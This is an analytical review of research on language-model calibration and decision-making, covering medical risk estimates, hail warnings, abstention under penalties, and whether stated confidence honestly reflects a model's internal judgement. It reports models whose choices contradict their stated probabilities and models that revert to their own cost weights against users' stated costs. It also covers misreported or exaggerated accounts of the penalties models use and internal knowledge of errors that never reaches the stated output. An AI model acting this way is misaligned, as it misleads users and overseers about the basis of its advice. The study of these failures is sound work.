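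Qwen-2's probabilities were almost worthless at face value, but they could have been useful to a doctor who had a record of past forecasts and outcomes. Shi and colleagues also report how well each model separated the patients at its best cutoff, which for Qwen-2 was 0.55. Of the patients above it, 28.8% died, compared with 12.6% of those below. A doctor with a 15% threshold who treated only the patients above the cutoff would have had a net benefit of about 46.5 per 1,000, more than SWEDEHEART-AI achieved at face value, and a relative value of 0.14. These figures somewhat overstate Qwen-2's usefulness, because the researchers chose the cutoff using the same patients. SWEDEHEART-AI would also have reached a net benefit of about 65.5 with its own best cutoff. Both language models are small and long outdated.

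Probabilities from newer medical systems can be just as misleading when used without correction. *MedJev* (2026) tested a model that was well calibrated on exam-style questions, with an ECE of 0.039 on MedQA. When it predicted deaths in hospital without being adapted to the task, it gave an average probability of 31.2%, but only 2.6% of the patients died. Anyone who treated patients above a threshold of 10% or 20% would have treated far too many people. Corrections learned on one task didn't consistently work on another.

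*Cite What You Explore* (2026) used separate data to recalibrate the disease-risk estimates from three language-model systems before plotting their net benefit. The raw estimates from all three had worse Brier scores than always forecasting the base rate. At every threshold tested, the recalibrated estimates had a higher net benefit than sending every patient for review. This is a weak test at thresholds above the disease's base rate, where reviewing nobody is already better than reviewing everyone.

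In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) come closest to producing a value curve for current general models. They asked GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and other models for the probability that a patient in a written case needed emergency care, without mentioning costs or what would follow. For every possible threshold, they plotted the share of emergencies caught against the share of other patients sent to hospital unnecessarily. If a missed emergency is five times as bad as an unnecessary referral, for instance, a user who takes the probabilities at face value would refer every patient whose stated probability is above 1/6.

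The models ranked the patients very well, with AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99, but most of the probabilities were poorly calibrated. Yamin and colleagues therefore suggest that a hospital choose its threshold from a modest sample of its own reviewed cases. This does not change the stated probabilities, and it works as long as their relationship to the outcomes stays stable.

The sample may need to be larger than "modest" suggests. The main test had 576 cases, 64 of them emergencies, but the researchers produced these by varying details such as race and sex in 16 ways, so the 64 emergencies probably come from only four distinct medical stories. A broader set with 640 emergencies included urgent cases where doctors were unsure whether the patient needed the emergency department or could see a doctor within a day or two. The AUCs on that set were lower, at 0.88 to 0.94.

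## Whether models act on the probabilities they state

A weather office states the chance of frost, and a fruit grower compares it with a cost-loss ratio to decide whether to light the heaters. An AI assistant can do both jobs. If it advises a grower not to light the heaters tonight, it may have estimated the chance of frost at 2%, or it may have estimated 20% and given more weight to saving fuel than to saving fruit. The grower can't tell which from the advice. A long record of well-calibrated probabilities wouldn't tell the grower either, because the assistant may not use the probabilities it states when it decides what to advise.

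### Two sources of regret

Sun and colleagues ask a model for a probability and, separately, for a decision with stated costs. They use problems where they know the true probability $p^*$, so luck doesn't affect the score. Let $L(a,p)$ be the expected cost of action $a$ when the event has probability $p$. The method compares three actions: the best one given the true probability ($a^*$), the best one given the probability the model stated ($a^{\hat p}$), and the one the model chose ($\hat a$). Regret is the extra expected cost of the model's choice, and it splits in two:

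$$\underbrace{L(\hat a,p^*)-L(a^*,p^*)}_{\text{total regret}} = \underbrace{L(a^{\hat p},p^*)-L(a^*,p^*)}_{\text{belief loss}} + \underbrace{L(\hat a,p^*)-L(a^{\hat p},p^*)}_{\text{optimisation residual}}$$

Belief loss is the loss a user would incur by acting on the stated probability. The optimisation residual is the amount by which the model's own choice raises or lowers that loss.

For example, suppose a false hail warning costs 2, a missed hailstorm costs 8 and a correct decision costs nothing. It is then best to warn when the chance of hail is above 2/(2 + 8), or 20%. If the true chance is 30%, a warning has an expected cost of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, and staying silent has an expected cost of 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. Four models might do the following:

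| Stated probability | Action | Belief loss | Optimisation residual | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | warns | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | stays silent | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 40% | stays silent | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | warns | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

The model in the last row correctly warns of hail even though the probability it states is below the 20% threshold. Someone who saw only its warnings would think it as good as the model in the first row, but someone who applied the threshold to its stated probability would be caught in the hail.

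Stating 40% when the true probability is 30% causes no belief loss here, because both are above the threshold. Belief loss arises only when the threshold lies between the stated and the true probability. If the two costs always add up to the same amount, the average belief loss over evenly spread thresholds is proportional to the squared difference between the two probabilities. This is again the Brier score's average over users. Sun and colleagues also divide each regret by the largest one possible, 8 in this example, so that problems with high costs don't dominate the average.

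### Known probabilities and nine thresholds

In the main test, the model gets a table of past cases, each with up to five yes/no features and an outcome, and has to judge a new case. The chance of a positive outcome depends only on how many features are present. For each possible number of features, the table contains 50 cases, and the share with positive outcomes exactly matches the true probability. The true probabilities run from 2% to 98%, and each problem comes in five random orderings.

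One prompt asks for the probability and tells the model that it will get a Brier-type score. In separate conversations, nine other prompts ask for a decision with costs that set the threshold at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. A model that tossed a coin for every decision would have an average regret of about 0.22.

On the easiest problems, with no features or one, several models had no regret at any threshold. They were GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort, and Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort. With five features, none was perfect:

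| Model | Reasoning effort | Belief loss | Optimisation residual | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | none | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.034 |
| GPT-5.5 | medium | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.021 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | none | 0.014 | 0.043 | 0.057 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | medium | 0.029 | 0.000 | 0.029 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | minimal | 0.011 | 0.034 | 0.045 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | high | 0.022 | 0.002 | 0.024 |
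| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.020 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.022 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | none | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.093 |

For the OpenAI and Gemini models in the table, reasoning removed most of the optimisation residual. Claude Sonnet's residual was small even without reasoning. On problems with three features, Qwen, which ran without reasoning, was much better at stating probabilities than at acting on them. Its total regret was 0.149, but applying the thresholds to its stated probabilities would have reduced that to 0.017.

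Reasoning also seems to have doubled the belief loss of GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, but this is probably an artefact. The prompt doesn't specify that only the number of features matters, so a model that reasons may look for past cases with exactly the same features as the new one. When Sun and colleagues rescored the answers using the frequency among exact matches as the truth, GPT-5.5's total regret at medium effort fell from 0.021 to about zero, and GPT-5.4 Mini's fell from 0.029 to 0.013. Exact matching is noisy because some combinations of features occur only about five times in the table, but it is a reasonable way to interpret the prompt.

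A simpler check doesn't require knowing the true probability. A model that acts when the threshold is 60% should also act when it is 30%, so its nine decisions should switch at most once as the threshold rises. If they switch back and forth, no single probability can explain them. GPT-5.5 at medium effort always switched at most once. Without reasoning, it did so in 82% to 90% of problems, depending on the number of features. Qwen's rate fell from 71% with no features to 45% with five.

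Bad decisions could mean that the model can't work with costs, or that it decides with a different probability from the one it states. To separate these explanations, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 its own stated probability and asked it only to choose. These are the shares of decisions that agreed with the stated probability:

| What GPT-5.5 had when it chose | No reasoning | Medium reasoning |
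|---|---|---|
| The evidence, in a new conversation | 87.0% | 98.4% |
| The evidence and its own stated probability | 89.9% | 99.8% |
| Its stated probability without the evidence | 87.7% | 100% |

With reasoning, GPT-5.5 can clearly apply a threshold, so its few disagreements probably came from using a slightly different probability in each conversation. Without reasoning, it chose wrongly about one time in eight even when it was given the probability, which suggests that it had trouble with the costs. Sun and colleagues add that the model may not have fully accepted the probability it was given. A user who knows the costs can compare the probability with the threshold in one line of code instead of leaving that step to the model.

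### Training on beliefs, decisions or both

Sun and colleagues then tried to improve Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. They compared four rewards:

- Belief training rewards a stated probability close to the true one.
- Decision training rewards a choice with low regret.
- Mixed training uses half the examples for each, in separate conversations.
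- Sequential training first rewards the stated probability, then shows the costs and rewards the action that this probability implies.

One of the three tasks was hail warning. The true probabilities came from HailFinder, a 1996 statistical model of severe weather in Colorado whose builders included Murphy and Winkler. The language model read short descriptions of seven atmospheric conditions, estimated the chance of significant or severe hail in the Denver warning area, and decided whether to issue a warning at each of the nine thresholds. The table shows the change from the untrained model on 500 test cases, and negative numbers are improvements. The first three columns of results are for probabilities and decisions from separate conversations. In the last column, the model stated its probability and then decided in the same conversation.

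| Training | Belief loss | Optimisation residual | Total regret | Total regret, probability stated first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | −0.125 | +0.101 | −0.024 | −0.111 |
| Decisions | −0.020 | −0.165 | −0.184 | −0.032 |
| Mixed | −0.136 | −0.023 | −0.159 | −0.123 |
| Sequential | −0.136 | +0.128 | −0.008 | −0.122 |

Belief training made the probabilities much better but hardly improved the warnings, unless the model had just written its probability down. Decision training produced the best warnings in separate conversations but improved the probabilities only slightly. It also reduced the share of warnings that agreed with the stated probabilities by 12 percentage points, so the probabilities explained the warnings less well than before.

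Decision training doesn't always have that side effect. On a second task, about whether patients had a respiratory infection, it improved agreement by 18 points. On the synthetic tables, it improved decisions less than any other method, perhaps because there is no easy shortcut from 300 rows of data to the right label. The last column also understates the effect of training, because the untrained model already made better decisions when it stated its probability first and so had less room to improve.

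Mixed training was the safest choice for Qwen because it lowered regret in every task and both formats. The gains also extended to thresholds left out of training. However, results for a second small model, Llama 3.1 8B, were less consistent than their summary suggests. Belief training raised Llama's total regret on hail warnings by 0.228 in separate conversations and by 0.042 when it stated the probability first. The larger figure is doubtful because the same results show belief loss falling by 0.466 in one format and 0.053 in the other, although the prompt for the probability was identical. But even by the smaller figure, belief training made Llama's warnings worse while improving its probabilities.

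### Whose costs the model applies

The prompts in those experiments included the costs. People who ask for advice often leave them out, so the model has to weigh the outcomes itself.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked whether a model's stated probabilities could explain its decisions, whatever weight is given to each kind of error. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of illness and diagnoses 20 of them as ill. If the 30% reflects all the information the model has about each patient, those 20 should turn out to be ill no more often than the other 80. If they are ill more often, the decisions contain information that the stated probability leaves out, and so add resolution in Murphy's sense.

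The researchers tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four kinds of diagnosis: heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the test. Recalibrating the probabilities didn't help, as expected, since relabelling them can't add information. But the gaps were mostly small. Knowing the model's decision as well as its stated probability reduced the squared error in predicting the illness by 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek, and by 15% for Llama. The models' choices usually shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. This pattern was clear in 9 of the 16 combinations, and only Llama on the fever cases clearly broke it.

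In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied the same models. They took the stated probabilities as given and found the penalties for different outcomes that best explained when each model diagnosed an illness, ruled it out or deferred the decision. They also asked the models which penalties they were using. The penalties the models reported matched only 24% to 60% of their decisions, while the fitted penalties matched 61% to 82%. The fitted penalties have an advantage because they come from the same decisions, but there are so few of them that this can hardly explain the whole gap. When asked, all the models exaggerated how much worse they considered a missed illness than a false diagnosis.

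When the prompt specified the costs, the models' implied costs usually moved towards them, but often by the wrong amount. They moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning. Suppose a doctor considers a missed illness ten times as bad as a false diagnosis, while the model's decisions imply that it is twice as bad when the prompt doesn't specify the costs. If deferring isn't an option, the doctor's threshold for diagnosing illness is a risk of 1/11, or 9%, and the model's is 1/3. If the prompt then states the doctor's costs and the model's ratio moves halfway towards the doctor's, on the logarithmic scale that the researchers use, the ratio becomes about 4.5 and the threshold 18%. The model would rule out illness in every patient with a risk between 9% and 18%, against the doctor's wishes.

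The results of this study support the worry that a user who states their costs still can't be sure which threshold the model will apply. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was the most likely to stop short of the target, Llama was the most likely to overshoot, and some cases moved the wrong way. Sun and colleagues summarise the study as finding that models tend to revert to their own preferences, which fits the GPT-5 result but not the other two.

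Putting the true probability in the prompt also made these models defer less, as if the cost of deferring had risen. Yamin and colleagues had predicted how much each model would gain from the true probabilities if its costs stayed the same, but the predicted gains had a slightly negative correlation with the actual ones (−0.26). For prompts that changed the costs, the correlation was 0.56. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and the near-perfect agreement of GPT-5.5 in the later experiment suggests that newer models may handle a supplied probability better, at least when the prompt also states the costs.

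### Answering or passing

A model faces a decision like this whenever it can either answer a question or admit that it doesn't know. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $\lambda$ points and a pass scores 0. If the answer is right with probability $p$, answering pays when

$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With a penalty of 2, the model should answer only if it is more than two thirds likely to be right. With a penalty of 10 the threshold is 91%, and with 100 it is 99%.

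In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models for answers and confidence, with prompts that set penalties of up to 100 for wrong answers. The models almost never declined to answer, however high the penalty. Also telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference. The table shows average scores for five of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, at penalties of 10 or more. The scores are scaled so that different penalties count about equally.

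| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit the confidence | Score with own decisions | Score with the threshold imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 94% | 49% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

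The last column shows each model's score when an answer counts only if its stated confidence is above the threshold, regardless of the model's own choice. All ten models scored higher under this rule, so their stated confidence contained useful information that they hadn't acted on. But all ten still scored below 0, which is the score for passing on every question. The remaining losses come from overconfidence. GPT-5 nano lost almost nothing under the rule because its stated confidence was rarely close to 100%, while Qwen3-Next, with an average confidence of 94%, kept losing points on answers that should have had lower confidence.

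Wang and colleagues also found that stated confidence stayed the same as the penalty rose. A good forecaster's confidence should stay the same, because a higher penalty changes the threshold but not the chance that the answer is right, yet they count this as a lack of cost-awareness.

These results look much worse than GPT-5.5's in the synthetic test. The models were older or smaller, but the task also differed, because one of the two options was to give no answer. Many benchmarks score a missing answer as zero, the same as a wrong one, so models may have learned that guessing is always better than not answering.

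Small models can also make the opposite mistake, passing on questions when their stated confidence favors answering. The audit of confidence signals by Ghosh and colleagues included a test with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. In a separate prompt, the same Qwen2.5 models had to state their confidence from 0 to 100, and 13,121 of the 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. At that confidence, answering has a higher expected score than passing, but the models passed on 26.8% of these questions. The rank correlation between stated confidence and the decision to answer was −0.069, so higher confidence went with very slightly more passing. The correlation was somewhat higher, at 0.247, when the models stated their confidence as one of the audit's five labels.

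Passing may often have been the right decision. The models were right on only 28% of the 842 questions that the audit used to compare signals, and answering with a 28% chance of being right loses an average of 1.16 points. Passing despite a stated 90% could therefore have a negative optimisation residual, like warning of hail after stating 10%. The audit shows that a reader could not have predicted these passes from the stated percentages, but not how many of them avoided a wrong answer.

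The best public evidence on guessing by current models comes from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis. It asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and lets models decline to answer. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. In October 2026, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, the firm reported a rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, it reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported 51% for GPT-6 Astra and 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the firm changed the question set in October, so the rates for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2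 Astra aren't directly comparable.

These figures show that leading models differ enormously in how often they decline to answer instead of answering wrongly, but not which model makes the best decisions about when to answer. A perfectly calibrated model might have a 90% chance of being right on 80 questions and a 20% chance on 20 others. If it sensibly answers the first group and passes on the second, it gets 8 wrong answers among 28 responses that aren't correct, a rate of 29%. It could reach 0% by refusing everything. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by today's standards, has one of the lowest rates on the list, at 8%.

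The net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones and ignores refusals, is a better guide. It corresponds to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 50%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, with an accuracy of 79%. This implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of questions it didn't get right where it gave a wrong answer instead of refusing, is therefore roughly 57%.

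The firm's overall ranking creates a different incentive. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy counts for 10% of the index and avoiding hallucinations for 5%. With Fable's figures, replacing a refusal with a correct answer would slightly lower the index, because having one fewer refusal raises the hallucination rate, which lowers the index by more than the extra accuracy raises it.

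None of these scores uses a stated probability. A model with a hallucination rate of 59% might state a probability of 30% for its guesses, which would let a reader discard them, or it might state 95%. A hallucination rate of 4% shows that a model usually declines to answer when it would otherwise have been wrong, but not that its percentages are calibrated.

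## Whether a well-calibrated number is an honest one

If a model's percentages turn out to be well calibrated over thousands of claims, many people would conclude that it has been honest about its uncertainty. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A stated probability is honest if it matches the speaker's judgement, which Murphy called consistency.
2. Under a proper score, forecasters can expect their best result when they state their judgement.
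3. A forecaster with good calibration has therefore been stating its judgement.

The first premise is a reasonable definition and the second is a theorem, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. The theorem is about the score a forecaster expects given its beliefs, and there are other ways to get a good record. Calibration is also only one part of a proper score.

Suppose a model can sort 1,000 claims into 600 that are 10% likely and 400 that are 60% likely, but states 30% for all of them. It is perfectly calibrated, yet it misreports its judgement every time. The Brier score penalises this, giving the model 0.21 instead of the 0.15 it could have had (lower is better). But an outsider can't detect the misreporting from that score, because a model that couldn't sort the claims and stated 30% for all of them would also get 0.21.

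A sincere model can also be badly calibrated. Suppose it believes that each of a set of claims has a 90% chance of being true, and states 90%, but only 60% of them are true. Its average Brier score would be 0.09 if 90% were the right probability, but it is 0.33. The stated probability is wrong, but it accurately reports what the model believes.

Suppose the developer notices the mistake and adds a program that changes every 90% to 60%. The published numbers are now calibrated, but the model's judgement is still 90%, so by the first premise they aren't honest reports of it. This seems harsh, because the developer could truthfully say that claims like these have come true 60% of the time. That statement is honest as long as nobody presents it as the model's opinion. Honesty is harder to judge if the developer makes the correction by training, because the model then writes "60%" itself and a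 reader can't tell whether its judgement has changed or only its output.

The argument would work better if we also assumed that the forecaster's judgement is calibrated. A large gap between stated probabilities and outcomes would then be a sign of misreporting. That assumption is plausible for weather forecasters, who learn the outcome every day. We have no independent reason to accept it for a language model, and a model with overconfident judgement can have a perfect calibration record if it routinely reports probabilities lower than it believes.

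### Seidenfeld's objections

In *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld criticised the use of calibration as a standard for probabilities. One of his objections is that a forecaster whose probabilities obey the rules of probability, and who learns the outcomes along the way, is almost certain that their forecasts will be calibrated in the long run. Two such forecasters who disagree will both be almost certain of this, so the prospect of long-run calibration gives no reason to prefer either one's opinion.

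This objection matters less to someone checking a language model from outside, who has a record of actual outcomes and doesn't need to rely on what the forecaster expects. Seidenfeld's objection about the short run is more serious. He argued that a calibration score over a limited number of forecasts is improper, and gives forecasters a reason to ignore what they know about each case and forecast a more predictable average instead.

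Take ten unrelated days, five with a 10% chance of rain and five with a 90% chance, and a forecaster who knows this. If the forecaster states 10% and 90%, chance alone produces an expected reliability error of

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{0.1\times0.9}{5}+\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{0.9\times0.1}{5}=0.018$$

If the forecaster states 50% every day, the calibration penalty comes only from the difference between the overall frequency of rain and one half, which has an expected square of $10\times0.09/10^2=0.009$. Withholding the information therefore halves the expected calibration penalty, but it raises the expected Brier score from 0.09 to 0.25, so a forecaster judged on the whole score has no incentive to do it. A developer who chose among versions of a model by ECE on a small test would reward this kind of concealment, probably without noticing.

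Seidenfeld also warned that surveys of calibration, and any corrections based on them, are useless unless they account for how the questions are connected. Philosophical work on accuracy now often starts from strictly proper scores instead. *Accuracy and Calibration*, an essay from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, calls a score strictly proper if someone who gives 70%, for example, expects any other probability to be less accurate by that score.

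### What a language model's judgement could be

All of this assumes that there is a judgement for the number to match. One candidate is the probability the model assigns to its answer as the next word. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is a poor choice for models that reason before answering. The reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model writes it, so the probability mostly measures how reliably the model copies out its own conclusion, and it is near 1 whether or not the answer is right.

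*Position* offers another candidate, treating confidence as a self-description. On this view, a number is honest if it matches how often the model gets the question right over many attempts. This is easy to measure, but it makes honesty the same as calibration by definition, so no model could be sincerely mistaken about its abilities.

A third approach keeps the two apart. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses the term "faithful calibration" for agreement between how sure a model sounds and how sure it is, regardless of the facts. For a response with $L$ sentences, the score is

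$$F = 1-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left|\text{decisiveness}_l-\text{confidence}_l\right|$$

where decisiveness is how certain each sentence sounds to a human reader and confidence is an estimate of the model's own certainty. A one-sentence answer that sounds 90% sure when the model is 50% sure scores 0.6. This is Murphy's consistency with a number attached, but the result is only as good as the estimate of the model's certainty.

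It is an open question whether language models have degrees of belief to estimate. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers who attribute degrees of belief to models should be taken literally, as making claims that can be true or false. They consider it plausible that models have such beliefs, though the evidence is inconclusive. Even if models do have them, they think the usual experimental techniques may fail to detect them, in which case most published attributions are false.

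The audit of Qwen2.5 models by Ghosh and colleagues gives some support to that worry. If its three formats (a number, a label, and a decision to answer or pass) all measured one underlying judgement, they should have ranked the answers similarly. The researchers set a minimum rank correlation of 0.60 in advance.

| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.126 |
| Number and decision | −0.069 |
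| Label and decision | 0.247 |

Stated confidence was also nearly unrelated to the other two signals in the audit, agreement among samples and the internal probe. The pooled correlation with the probe was 0.086. It rose to 0.83 after the researchers recalibrated each combination of model and task, but they attribute most of that rise to differences in task difficulty.

These results may mean that the models had no stable judgement and produced a number or a label on the spot for each prompt. If so, it makes no sense to call the numbers honest or dishonest.

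The other reading is that there was a judgement but the prompts elicited it poorly. The numbers were close to useless because 87% of them were 90 or higher, which left little variation to correlate with anything else. The decision to pass depends on how a model weighs the penalty as well as on its confidence. The probe's target was whether repeated answers would disagree, not whether the answer was right. These problems could explain much of the low correlation, but numbers and labels ask for the same thing in different words, so the weak link between them is still hard to reconcile with a single judgement.

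### Evidence from inside the models

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the number reflects something inside the model. The researchers mainly studied Google's Gemma 3 27B as it answered trivia questions and then rated its confidence. They found a representation of confidence at the line break just after the answer. A language model processes text from left to right, so the request for a rating, which came later, could not have influenced that representation.

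To test whether the internal state at the line break affected the stated confidence, the researchers copied that state from a low-confidence question into the model's processing of a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer hadn't changed. Swapping states between two questions with similar confidence had much less effect. The researchers also blocked the model's access to the answer while it produced the rating, and the results indicated that it was retrieving a stored assessment rather than computing a new one. The stored assessment also explained a good deal of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities didn't.

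Kumaran and colleagues found similar evidence in Qwen 2.5 7B, which is the same size and family as the largest models in the audit. A model can therefore have a stored assessment and still give answers that barely agree across formats. This favours the view that elicitation is at least partly at fault. However, restoring the stored state in a disrupted model brought back only part of its original confidence, so other processes may also contribute to the number the model states.

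An assessment that a model stores internally may still be inaccurate. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found two separate signals in one model's internal activations. One weighted sum of the activations had a correlation of 0.80 with how often the model was right, even when nobody had asked about confidence. A different weighted sum governed the confidence the model stated. The two were nearly orthogonal, meaning that changing one barely affects the other. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced inflated confidence in wrong answers to a small set of internal components, and substantially improved calibration by intervening on them. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes this line of work as showing a "readout failure", in which the information exists inside the model but doesn't reach the text.

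A researcher can predict such a model's errors from its activations, but this doesn't show that the model knows it is probably wrong and doesn't admit it. The researcher's prediction isn't necessarily the model's judgement, just as a doctor who can predict a patient's illness from a blood test hasn't learned what the patient believes. These models are sincere but overconfident if their judgement is whatever produces the stated number, and they are misreporting if it is the signal in the activations that tracks accuracy. The experiments so far don't settle which description is right, and there may be no fact that would settle it.

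Some of the evidence for hidden knowledge is also weaker than it looks. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a forecasting model's predictions with a stated confidence of 0.93 were correct 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 only 44% of the time. A probe trained on the model's internal states had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated numbers. But the probe was no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones, since the two had almost identical AUCs (0.756 and 0.758). Recalibrating the stated numbers would probably give about the same improvement on these questions. On questions from one unfamiliar news source, however, the stated numbers were much worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.587.

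### Training on proper scores

If prompts are bad at eliciting a judgement, a developer can try rewarding the model for stating one. Ordinary training on reasoning gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing and doesn't penalise overconfidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a Brier penalty. With $z=1$ for a right answer, $z=0$ for a wrong one and stated confidence $c$, the reward is

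$$R = z-(c-z)^2$$

Subtracting the Brier score from a reward for correctness fixes the problem that a model can get a perfect Brier score by deliberately answering wrongly and stating 0%. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states $p$, the expected reward is $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its probability honestly.

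The logarithmic score doesn't work here. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated probability of 0% would earn a reward of 0, while an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would earn more by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer was less than about 65% likely to be right.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often lack the information it needed.

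| Training | Accuracy | AUC | Brier score | ECE | ECE on six other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The model trained on correctness alone got the same Brier score as if it had stated 100% for every answer. Adding the Brier penalty removed nearly all of that overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy. Resolution improved less. The model trained with the penalty scored 0.21, and stating 62.1% every time would have scored 0.235, so its skill was only about 0.1.

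The training prompt also asked the model to write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number. Without this analysis, the trained model's ECE was 0.09 instead of 0.03, and it used less than half as many tokens. Adding the same analysis to the model trained only on correctness reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that the parts of such a reward conflict during training, and proposes a method called DCPO that separates them. This is compatible with Damani's proof, which concerns the best final result rather than the path of training. The conflict may not matter much in practice. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared both methods on Qwen3-8B. DCPO had a lower ECE on mathematics (0.12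 against 0.14) but a slightly higher one on other subjects (0.32 against 0.31), and accuracy was about the same.

Wang and colleagues identify a different obstacle. Before this training, the three models they examined put fewer than 5% of their answers below 50% confidence, even though many of the answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model tries. If it states the value $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the push towards or away from that value is

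$$\pi_i(u_i-J)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating $c_i$ and $J$ is the average over all values. A number that the model states 1% of the time therefore gets a fiftieth of the push that an equally good number gets if the model states it half the time. After training with Damani's reward, Qwen3-8B was 39% less accurate on one set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 10% lower.

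Their remedy is a round of supervised training beforehand. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a target probability halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 1 if the answer was right, or 0 if it was wrong. If the model succeeds 40% of the time, right answers get a target of 70% and wrong ones 20%, so the average over all 50 answers is still 40%. They use equal numbers of examples for each target so that the model learns to use the whole scale, and they train it on the reasoning only when the answer was right. Combined with Damani's reward, this lowered the ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other subjects.

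On the other subjects, the supervised round alone brought the stated probabilities closer to the observed frequencies on average (ECE fell from 0.47 to 0.25) but made them worse at picking out errors (AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.61).

### Changed judgement or changed reporting

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) looks inside a model before and after such training. The reward is $2p-p^2$ for a right answer and $-p^2$ for a wrong one, which is Damani's formula multiplied out. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and the share of wrong answers given with strong overconfidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. Training changed the model's output almost entirely at the digit that expresses confidence, and the reasoning before it stayed much the same. The geometry of the internal representations at that digit hardly changed either. Guo and colleagues conclude that training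 sharpened a signal that was already there.

In Damani's experiment, the Brier penalty raised the AUC from 0.50 to 0.69 at nearly the same accuracy. This was more than a relabelling of the old numbers, which can't raise the AUC if it keeps them in order. Wang and colleagues' evidence is mixed. They report that the AUC did not rise during training with Damani's reward, and say that the model only moved its confidence among a few values it used often. But their final results on mathematics show an AUC of 82.4%, compared with 71.9% for the untrained model.

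So training can add information to the stated number. That information may come from a judgement the model had already made, as Guo and colleagues think, or from a newly learned skill of predicting its own errors. Such a skill doesn't require a prior judgement, since Damani's separate classifier reached an AUC of 0.66 after being trained on another model's questions and answers.
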